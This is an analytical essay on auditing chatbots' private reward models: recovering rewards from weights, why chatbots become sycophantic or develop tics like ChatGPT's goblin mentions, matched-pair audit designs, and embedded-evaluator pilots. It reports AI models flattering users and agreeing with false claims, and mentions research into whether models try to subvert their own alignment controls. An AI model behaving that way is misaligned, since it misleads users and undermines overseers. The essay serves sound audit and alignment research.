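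Two other results from the study are more informative. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The team also saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Several versions classified toxicity about equally well but scored the sentences differently, with some mostly punishing toxic text and others mostly rewarding clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues call this variety a strength, since each version could represent a different human preference. That may help someone choosing a reward for a new model, but it leaves an auditor uncertain about which reward the developer used.

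The same group later tried to measure that uncertainty in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) by estimating a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution narrows as more pairs of answers are added, and it also flags prompts on which the recovered reward is unreliable. This is a clear improvement, but the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of text features, and it sets the reward's scale in advance. A narrow distribution shows only that the data leave little doubt given those assumptions, so an auditor could be confident in the wrong reward if the assumptions are false.

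IR³ has the strongest results so far. Beigi and colleagues take one answer from the trained policy and four from the reference model, and train a separate network to pick out the trained policy's answer. The network never needs the models' probabilities. To see why this works, return to answers A and B from the earlier example, and suppose that one came from each model. The odds that A is the trained policy's answer are

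(0.40 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.20) = 4 to 1.

The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, which is the reward gap of 0.14 divided by β. A network that learns the right odds has therefore learned the reward, except for the same two unknowns as before.

The team started from Llama 2 7B, trained it on each of five known reward models, and collected about 50,000 pairs of answers for each.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation with recovered reward | Same choice between two answers | Overlap in top-scoring 10% |
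|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum correlation, but it is the maximum in these results. The lowest correlation was for ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, as production rewards do. The correlation was 0.79 with only 5,000 pairs, and going from 50,000 pairs to 100,000 did not increase it.

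Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers to the original policy's 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In a comparison of methods, the new policy's KL divergence from the original was 0.024, which sounds tiny. But the untrained reference model's was only 0.0458, so by this measure the recovered reward closed about half the distance. (The paper is careless with decimal points in some of its other divergences, so this figure is tentative.)

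These experiments used nearly ideal conditions, with one reward, one round of reinforcement learning and a known reference model. IR³ can also break a recovered reward into features and identify those behind a bad habit, but it needs 100 to 500 examples of the habit to do so. It probably would not have found the Meta chatbot's goodbyes unless someone had already noticed them.

### Training that stops early

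The formula describes the best possible policy, but real training stops before reaching it. If stopping early shrank every log-ratio by the same proportion, it would only look like a larger β, but training scores common answers far more often than rare ones. An answer that the policy gives 20% of the time gets thousands of scores, while one that it gives once in 100,000 tries may get none. Even if the reward model would score both answers the same, the developer could wrongly appear indifferent to the rare one.

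What a policy learns also depends on the model it starts from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this with simple tasks, such as producing a target string. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model to make the target more or less likely. The starting model, the prompts and the reward all affected how often training succeeded. An outsider who sees a small log-ratio can't tell whether the reward was small or the policy had trouble finding the answer.

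The same caution applies to prompts that weren't in the training data. A chat model may flatter users about their poetry because training rewarded flattery about business plans. The log-ratio for a flattering answer to the poetry prompt would then be large, even though no reward model had ever scored an answer to that prompt.

### Several stages and a missing reference

Comparing a finished chat model with the pretrained one shows the combined effect of all rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning raises the probability of an agreeing answer from 0.10 to 0.30 and reinforcement learning then lowers it to 0.20, the comparison shows only the net rise from 0.10 to 0.20.

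| Compared with | Log-ratio for agreeing | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | log(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.69 | Training favored agreement |
| Fine-tuned model | log(0.20 / 0.30) = −0.41 | The reward discouraged agreement |

Only the second comparison is about the reward. The case is realistic, since Yang and colleagues found that three open models were already almost as sycophantic after fine-tuning as after preference training. The weights don't show that fine-tuning is a different kind of training. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning is mathematically equivalent to learning a reward from the example answers, and *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The log-ratio also doesn't identify the kind of reward, because according to *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), the same quantity underlies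 training on human preferences, DPO and training with automatic checks.

The right reference is therefore the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, which a developer may never release. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common workaround: treating the reference probability as 1 and scoring answers by the trained policy's probability alone. This can reverse a preference. If training lowers one answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises another's from 0.05 to 0.10, it favors the second, but the workaround scores the first higher. The workaround also favors short answers, because each extra token lowers an answer's probability. In RM-Bench's tests of four DPO models, leaving out the reference model lowered accuracy from 57.5–62.1% to 44.6–54.4%.

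For sycophancy, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how reasoning models respond to hints, offers a useful way to separate training from what was there before. It works with the log-odds of the hinted answer, which a reward of R raises by R/β under the formula. The effect of a hint on the trained model is

A + B − C

where A is the hint's effect on the starting model, B is the change that training made to hinted questions, and C is the change it made to the same questions without the hint. Suppose A is 2.0, B is 1.0 and C is 0.5. A tester who had only the trained model would measure an effect of 2.5 and might blame the reward for all of it. Most of it was there before training, which added only 0.5 to the effect.

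### Many rewards for one policy

Even perfect knowledge of both policies would not fully determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. They add that this ambiguity is harmless when all of those rewards lead to the same answer to the question being asked. The unknown constant for each prompt, for example, does not affect a test of whether agreement earns a higher reward than correction.

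The log-ratio of each token doesn't reliably show which part of an answer earned the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a policy doesn't determine the reward when decisions are made in sequence, as they are when a language model writes. With n situations and k possible actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because its probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so n of the reward's numbers remain free. For example, a developer could have rewarded a chatbot's compliment when it appeared or at the end of the answer, and the best policy would be the same.

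Cao and colleagues also show how to remove most of this freedom by observing the same reward under two different discount rates (how much weight later rewards get) or in sufficiently different environments. An outsider can't do either, because both would require new training runs on the developer's reward.

The policy also has to keep some randomness. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a policy that always picks the best action shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the rest. A chat model trained with almost no penalty comes close to being such a policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that changing the rewards for answers the policy never gives can leave its behavior unchanged.

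### What the weights can still show

An outsider can at best recover the net effect of training. In the earlier example of a two-component reward, the primary signal counted against agreement, user feedback counted in its favor, and the total was +0.08. A single reward model with a slight preference for agreement, or many other combinations of signals, would give the same total. No analysis of the two policies could distinguish these possibilities, let alone show what the raters thought or which instructions they followed.

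The net effect is still worth measuring because it is what reaches users. The most reliable way is to compare the checkpoints just before and after reinforcement learning, on answers that both models give fairly often, and to look only at the direction of the difference. For example, someone could compute the log-ratios of Shapira and colleagues' agreeing and correcting answers for each stage of OLMo 3's training. Ranking all one-token answers by MWLR has a further advantage over the bias catalogs because the researcher doesn't have to name a suspected bias first.

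None of these studies checked a recovered reward against the reward model behind a widely used chatbot. NVIDIA's release of the reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra could make such a check possible. Anyone who also had the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started could see how much the finished policy reflects that reward model's preferences, and how much the other rewards outweighed them.

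## What a closed model's outputs reveal about its reward

Outsiders can only send prompts to GPT, Claude or Gemini and study the answers. They can't compare checkpoints. Careful testing can show that a chatbot has a habit, when the habit changed and which prompts bring it out, but it usually can't show what caused the habit. OpenAI needed its own reward scores and training data to explain why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and its explanation still left some questions open.

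### Five possible sources of a habit

A chatbot may flatter users because it learned to from its pretraining text or fine-tuning examples, or because flattery received high reward during training. The developer may also have told it to be warm in the system prompt (standing instructions the chatbot receives before a conversation), or the chatbot may be adapting to stored information about the user.

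| Possible source | A test for outsiders | A test only the developer can run |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Check whether open pretrained models have the habit | Measure the habit in the chatbot's own pretrained checkpoint |
| Supervised examples | Fine-tune an open model on examples of the habit and see how far it spreads | Search the fine-tuning data, then retrain without those examples |
| Reward | Have stand-in raters or open reward models choose between answers with and without the habit | Score the same answers with the production reward, then retrain without the suspect signal |
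| System prompt | Query the model through the developer's programming interface (API) with different system prompts or none | Remove the production prompt for a random sample of users |
| Memory or personalization | Ask the same questions with and without an invented user profile | Switch memory off for a random sample of users |

Only the last two tests for outsiders are experiments on the chatbot itself. The others substitute a different model or different people, so a positive result shows only that the explanation is possible. The sources also overlap. For example, a chatbot that flatters users only when it has their profiles must still have learned in training to use profiles that way.

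Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used stand-in raters to study why chatbots overuse words like "delve" and "intricate". They first had the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. They then recruited 400 people from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that tuning had made more common and one with few. Of the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, 52.4% favored the abstract with more of these words.

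Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent. They also ran a regression that accounts for repeated ratings by the same people. Based on its standard error, raters chose the abstract with more of these words between about 49% and 55% of the time, so there may be no preference at all. When that abstract contained "nuanced", the word that had increased most, raters chose it only 46.6% of the time. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that raters' tastes caused the overuse. Outsiders couldn't do even the first half of this study on a closed model, because it requires the pretrained version.

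### The goblin case

OpenAI first noticed in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published how often ChatGPT used either word before the launch.

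The habit became conspicuous with GPT-5.4. On the forum Hacker News, pants2, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, complained of seeing the word three times in four messages. Other users guessed that goblins were a compact metaphor for messy systems, or a kind of watermark. OpenAI could check which conversations the goblins came from. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

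Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

so "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt told the model to be playful, which could have explained this by itself. To check the reward, OpenAI took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

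This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to answers without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 78 to 234 per 10,000 answers, mentions without it would rise from 1 to about 3. In live use, the increases differed much more between personalities. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for "Quirky" and 64% for the default personality, according to figures PC Gamer reports from OpenAI's chart.

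OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples strengthened its habit of mentioning creatures. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. In March 2026, the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding app, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

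| Finding | Could outsiders have measured it? |
|---|---|
| Use of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 | Roughly, if they had saved enough answers from before and after |
| "Goblin" was far more frequent in Nerdy responses | Yes, by asking the same questions under each personality |
| Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of mentions | No, this required ChatGPT's traffic |
| GPT-5.5 had the habit without the Nerdy personality | Yes |
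| The Nerdy reward favored creature words in 76.2% of datasets | No, this required the reward signal |
| Mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy prompt | No, this required answers from throughout training |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words | No, this required the training data |

OpenAI has good but incomplete evidence that a reward contributed to the goblin mentions. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. It also changed the reward and the training data together when it fixed the problem, so the fix can't show how much each contributed.

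OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy reward's scores either. It could have been a reward model trained on raters' choices or an AI judge with a rubric, so we don't know whether any human rater liked the mentions of goblins.

### Why outsiders' tests missed the cause

Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, a blogger spent about an hour testing five GPT models for mentions of goblins, sending each prompt to each model ten times. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports the results and calls the study surface-level. When asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked without a system prompt what they would discuss about fantasy and adventure, the five models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers, neither from GPT-5.5. The blogger took this as evidence against an effect of RLHF, reasoning that such an effect should have shown up in these tests.

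The tests didn't measure ChatGPT's habit, which was to use creatures as metaphors when explaining something else. That habit needn't affect how it names an animal. Ten answers are also too few to detect a rare habit reliably. A habit that appears in 26% of answers has about a 5% chance of being absent from all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a habit that appears in 1% of answers, about 300 answers are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, searched far more conversations and found that the GPT models' use of creature words changed over time.

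The post also quotes several guesses about the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of raters had really liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasized their feedback. After OpenAI's account appeared, the post's discussion credited him with being right. OpenAI confirmed that a reward was involved but published nothing that confirms his guess about the raters.

### Similar behavior from different sources

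The mentions of goblins could have come from fine-tuning examples alone. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two open models on answers that always mentioned goblins, without using any reward. They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, then tested it under the others. The habit spread widely to other prompts in copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but in copies trained under some of the other prompts, it appeared mostly under the training prompt.

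Across this and three other behaviors, habits tended to spread less when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model. Zhao and colleagues also taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt before training it to do so under a particular prompt. This earlier training reduced the gap between that prompt and the others from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. Finding a habit under every prompt therefore doesn't show that the developer trained it under every prompt.

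Meta's experiments with judges' rubrics and user profiles show that sycophancy can also have more than one source. In the rubric experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write two rubrics for each of 20 values, one emphasizing the value and the other its opposite. They did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric emphasizing social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

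After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, copies of Llama 3.2 3B trained with emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for their paired opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, and it showed no sign of levelling off. But a model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so most of this sycophancy did not depend on the rubric.

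The second experiment added a profile of the user to the prompt without changing the models' weights. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A long conversation about math, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, so the increase didn't come simply from adding text.

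These figures don't show that personalization matters more than rubrics, because the experiments used different models and the team selected the values for their likely effect. But they do show why an outsider should begin with a fresh account, since much of GPT-4o Mini's flattery of someone with an extensive profile may disappear without the profile. The profile can't explain why it affects GPT-4o Mini so much more than Claude. That difference comes from how the developers built and trained the models, and the rewards they used may well contribute to it.

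### Inferring priorities from a chatbot's choices

Instead of counting words, researchers can look for the priorities that would explain a chatbot's choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. In a typical question, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake. The chatbot learns the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The model assumes that the probability of each option u is proportional to

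exp( α [ ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u) ] )

U_inf is higher when the listener can work out the true rating from the remark, and U_soc is higher when the remark suggests a good rating. U_pre is higher when the remark makes the speaker seem to have a certain balance, φ, between being kind and being informative, where 0 is all kindness and 1 is all information. The ω's are the weights on the three goals, and α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

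In an invented example, a speaker can call a one-star cake "terrible" or "not amazing". "Terrible" has U_inf = −0.2 and U_soc = 1.2, while "not amazing" has −1.5 and 2.2. With α set to 4 and the third goal left out, a speaker who puts a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness says "terrible" 92% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this falls to 42%. Murthy and colleagues work backward, using how often a chatbot picks each remark to infer the weights that best explain its choices.

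Murthy and colleagues tested older language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned before answering had values of φ about 0.2 higher, which means they presented themselves as more honest and less kind. Instructions to make the listener feel good lowered φ sharply in all three families. With those instructions, the models fitted the researchers' earlier prediction of sycophancy, in which a speaker tries to seem kind but puts little weight on information or on actual kindness.

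The method is useful for comparing releases because it summarizes many choices in a few numbers. But the accuracy of those numbers depends on how well the model of politeness describes the chatbot. The model assumes three goals, so it will assign weights to those three even if the chatbot follows some other pattern. Its fit was also modest, with an average squared error of 0.03 on choices not used to fit it, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters.

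Changing a trained model's instructions changes its ω's, so they are not the weights in its production reward. Murthy and colleagues also trained open Qwen and Llama models with the same reward model and preference data, and the Qwen models still ended up with more weight on information. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference dataset. Someone who saw only the finished chatbots could easily have attributed the difference to their rewards instead.

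*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses a language model to read answers from successive stages of training and list the objectives that would explain the changes. Outsiders don't have those answers for a closed model. They could use answers from successive releases instead, but the developer may have changed the pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and system prompt between releases, as well as the reward.

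### Which conclusions hold up

Outsiders can establish that a chatbot has a habit if they define the habit carefully and collect enough answers to suitable prompts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counts of phrases measure only the surface of the language. Showing sycophancy also requires checking whether the chatbot should have agreed.

Outsiders can also show that a habit changed with a particular release by putting the same questions to both versions with the same settings. The model's name is not enough to identify the version. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it with a less repetitive version under the same API name. A tester who didn't record dates could have mixed answers from the two. Outsiders can't test a version after the developer withdraws it,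 so they need to save its answers before then. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

The best-supported conclusion is usually that a model's habit depends on a prompt or profile, because outsiders can change the prompt or profile and keep the rest the same. Tests through the API are better controlled than tests in a chat app, where outsiders may not see all of the developer's instructions.

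None of this shows that a particular reward model or rater pool caused the sycophancy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a private reward model favors agreement. They think the chatbot has an 80% chance of being sycophantic if it does, and 60% if it doesn't, because sycophancy has other sources. Seeing that the chatbot is sycophantic then raises their estimate from 50% to only 57%. Finding that open reward models favor agreement might justify a higher starting estimate, but it wouldn't make the chatbot's behavior stronger evidence. Many possible rewards would be consistent even with the chatbot's weights, and its answers contain less information than its weights.

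### Why a missing habit doesn't show an unbiased reward model

With the same invented figures, finding no sycophancy would lower the probability of a biased reward model from 50% to 33%. This is useful evidence, but it leaves a substantial chance of bias, because the bias may hardly affect the chatbot or something else may hide its effect.

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) measured how much of a known bias in reward models reached the models trained on them. The Google researchers wanted a way to detect whether a developer trains on users' private documents. They placed a rare marker in some documents and rigged the feedback to favor an odd flourish, such as a string of emoji, when the marker was present. The reward models learned this preference well, scoring the flourish about 0.5 points higher with the marker than without it. The models trained on those rewards became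 only about 8% to 13% more likely to produce it.

Chen and colleagues say that 17% to 23% of the signal survived. This percentage compares reward points with logarithms of probabilities, so it isn't a true share, but the change in behavior was clearly small. A flourish's chance of appearing would rise from 1% to about 1.1%. Detecting that relative increase of 8% reliably by counting would take roughly 250,000 answers with the marker and as many without. Chen and colleagues instead used the models' token probabilities, which some APIs provide. In one set of tests, they identified 67% of the biased models and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. They had planted the bias themselves, so they knew exactly what to look for, unlike someone searching for an unknown bias.

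If the starting model almost never does something, even a strong reward bias toward it may not show in the trained model's outputs. Under the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. A phrase that appeared in one answer in a million before training would still appear in only about seven in a million afterward.

Other parts of the production reward can also cancel a bias, as OpenAI believed its primary signal had done for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. A system prompt can hide a bias in the model's outputs, as the Codex instruction was meant to do. A good result on one release is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI staff measured the rise in goblin mentions after GPT-5.1 and weren't worried, but by GPT-5.4 some users were seeing them every day.

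## What more access would show, and what disclosure could cost

Outsiders could answer most questions about private rewards without access to a reward model's weights, but different questions need different kinds of access. A few thousand scores from a private reward model would show more about its biases than any number of answers from the chatbot trained with it. Even a developer's complete rater guidelines wouldn't show whether its reward model favors flattery.

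### The least access that would answer each question

| Open question | Least access needed | Why less isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model have a bias found in open ones? | Scores on pairs of answers that outsiders choose | The chatbot's habits have other possible sources |
| Has the bias changed since the last release? | A bias report for every release, on the same unpublished test set | A single result may not apply to the next reward model |
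| Do the raters favor agreement? | Guidelines, rater demographics, and how often agreement won for each kind of claim | Guidelines show what the developer asked for, not what raters chose |
| Did a particular signal cause a habit? | An ablation: the developer retrains without that signal | Scores show that the reward favored the habit, not that it caused it |
| Does the reward model have biases that nobody suspects? | Full weights, or a large sample of training answers with their rewards | Chosen pairs test only for suspected biases |

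OpenAI or Anthropic could name the base model of its reward model in a single sentence, and outsiders would then know whether any open model belongs to the same family.

Ablations are the most expensive item short of full weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined at least three changes. Retraining the model with one of the three left out each time would take three runs, and testing every combination would take eight. A developer could save money by using smaller models, but the effect might differ at full scale.

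A bias report on a fixed test set is easy to produce, but Lamparth and colleagues proved that such a set can't show in general whether a correction persists through training. A developer could also tune its reward model to the test. The report would still be useful for tracking changes if an outside body kept the test set private.

### A scoring test with matched pairs

To test for sycophancy, researchers could start from questions with known answers. For each question they would write a true answer T and a false answer F, similar in length and tone. The reward model would score both answers after a neutral version of the question, then again after a version in which the user suggests F. The effect of the suggestion is

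D = [r(F) − r(T)] with the suggestion − [r(F) − r(T)] without it.

Suppose T scores 2.0 and F scores 0.5 after the neutral question, and they score 1.4 and 1.6 after the suggestion. Then D = 0.2 − (−1.5) = 1.7, and the false answer now scores higher than the true one. The two answers are the same in both versions, so a fixed bonus for length or formatting cancels out. Any constant that the reward adds for a particular prompt also cancels out.

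Scores have no natural unit, so the main result should be the cave rate that Fein and colleagues used. Of the questions where T ranks above F without the suggestion, this is the share where F ranks above T with it. The researchers should also test a version in which the user suggests T, because a reward model that ignores every suggestion would do well on the first measure but fail users who are right. A generative reward model compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, so the researchers should give it each pair in both orders.

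The number of usable questions needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

The required sample is largest when p = 0.5, where a margin of 3 percentage points takes 1,067 usable questions. If the reward model ranks T first on 80% of the neutral questions, the researchers need 1,334 questions in all. With three versions of each question and two answers per version, that makes about 8,000 scores. The same set is more than large enough to detect a rise in the cave rate from 40% to 50% between two releases, since an 80% chance of detecting that rise takes about 385 usable questions per release.

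These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the researchers wrote ten variants of each question, and results within each group of variants had a correlation of 0.2, they would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions. It is better to write one question about each fact.

The test also needs rules to keep either side from reporting only convenient results:

- The researchers register the questions, the main measure and the analysis with an outside body before the developer sees any of them.
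- Both sides agree on the reward model's version in advance. The developer can correct factual errors in the report but can't block the main result.
- The researchers publish a result for every bias they tested. If they test 20 independent biases at the usual 5% threshold and none exists, they still have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 brings this below 5%.
- The developer runs the pairs through every component of the production reward and reports the combined reward as well.
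- Someone checks a sample of the scores against training logs, in case the developer has connected a different reward model to the interface.

The last rule requires access to more than the scores. Without that rule, a developer could pass the test with a reward model that it never used in training.

### The arguments for opening reward models

Lambert made an early case for access in a 2023 post on Interconnects, calling for OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models through an API. He argued that everything a chatbot learns from human feedback passes through the reward model, so companies were asking the public to trust them about models of the public's own preferences. Researchers might also find weaknesses that the company could fix. He thought reward models carried less intellectual-property risk than base models, since people were already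 using the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude to train competitors.

Another 2023 post, *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* on the forum LessWrong, went further and argued that companies should release the reward models and their data. Most of its case concerns the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a model behave well. It argues that smaller developers could avoid paying to collect preferences, and that experts could contribute judgments ordinary raters can't make, such as whether a proof is correct. The post also argues that the public should be able to see the values built into AI systems.

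The post predicted that open reward models would dramatically outcompete anything a company could build alone. Open models have done well on public benchmarks, but nobody outside the leading companies can check the prediction against those companies' current reward models. The experts have mostly worked for private developers, which pay them through contractors, instead of contributing to open datasets.

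### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Lambert wasn't sure whether companies withheld access because they expected no demand or because competitors could use it to reproduce their models. The worry about competitors is reasonable, since one could submit millions of answer pairs and train its own reward model on the scores, much as Gao and colleagues trained proxies on the labels of a "gold" reward model. But the sycophancy test needs only about 8,000 scores. The developer could cap the number of queries and return only which answer scored higher. This would make copying much harder, and researchers could still calculate the cave rate. So although the risk of copying is a good argument against an open API, it is a weak argument against a limited test by approved researchers.

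NVIDIA has released production reward models without obvious harm to its business. That is some evidence that the fear of competition is exaggerated, though NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so it has less to lose than a company that sells access to a chatbot.

Privacy limits what developers can publish about preference data. If a developer broke down 500 raters by five countries, five age groups, two genders and three political leanings, the 150 combinations would have an average of 3.3 people each, and colleagues might recognize a rater. Reporting each characteristic separately would avoid most of this problem. The prompts are harder to release because some come from users' real conversations. A developer can protect both raters and users by running the analysis itself and publishing only win rates for large categories.

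Some commenters on the LessWrong post objected that open reward models would invite gaming. One thought that other developers would optimize too hard against the models, and that the backlash could outweigh the benefits. Another compared the likely result to search engine optimization, with people choosing words that score well but mislead. In reply, someone suggested using an open reward for training and a hidden one for testing. The hidden reward could expose a policy that had exploited the open one, but it wouldn't prevent the exploitation. Developers also already over-optimize against rewards that nobody else can see.

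The danger is greater for safety models, because an attacker with the weights could search for harmful answers that the model scores as safe. A small scoring test gives an attacker little information for that search.

### Access that exists now

The closest thing to an outside examination of a leading developer's reward began in late 2026. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, would spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. One of their four questions is whether training creates an incentive to do so, which is a question about the production reward.

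UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and examine the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available rewards. Outsiders could use such records to look for unsuspected biases. But the agreement covers only agreed models, periods and claims about subversion. The published accounts don't mention testing a reward model on selected pairs of responses or sharing information about raters.

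OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavorable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Under further terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers should learn where evidence is missing.

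OpenAI made agreements with three other organizations at the same time. METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, for which OpenAI covers only computing costs and facilities. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A reward model audit could usefully do the same.

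In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. That same month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires this level of access. The pilot falls short of that standard, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's, but the pilot still gives outsiders records of rewards that no public source contains.

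### Measuring what training selects for

Researchers with answers and rewards from a training run can measure which traits the reward is pushing up. Under the formula for the best policy, as the penalty weight β shrinks, the share p of answers with some trait changes at the rate

change in p per unit of 1/β = p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the reward. If 20% of answers mention goblins and those answers score 0.5 higher on average than the rest, the rate is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. If only 0.1% mention goblins, it is about 0.0005, and if none do, it is zero.

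*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a similar relationship, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, on small language models. The researchers gave each answer a hidden quality that determined its reward, then varied the correlation between that quality and a separate trait. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation tracked these changes very well. A trait could not spread if no answer displayed it.

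A trait can spread because it tends to accompany something the reward favors, as mentions of goblins may have accompanied playfulness. Training records alone would show that the word "goblin" was becoming more common, but researchers would need a matched-pair test to tell whether the reward favored the word itself.

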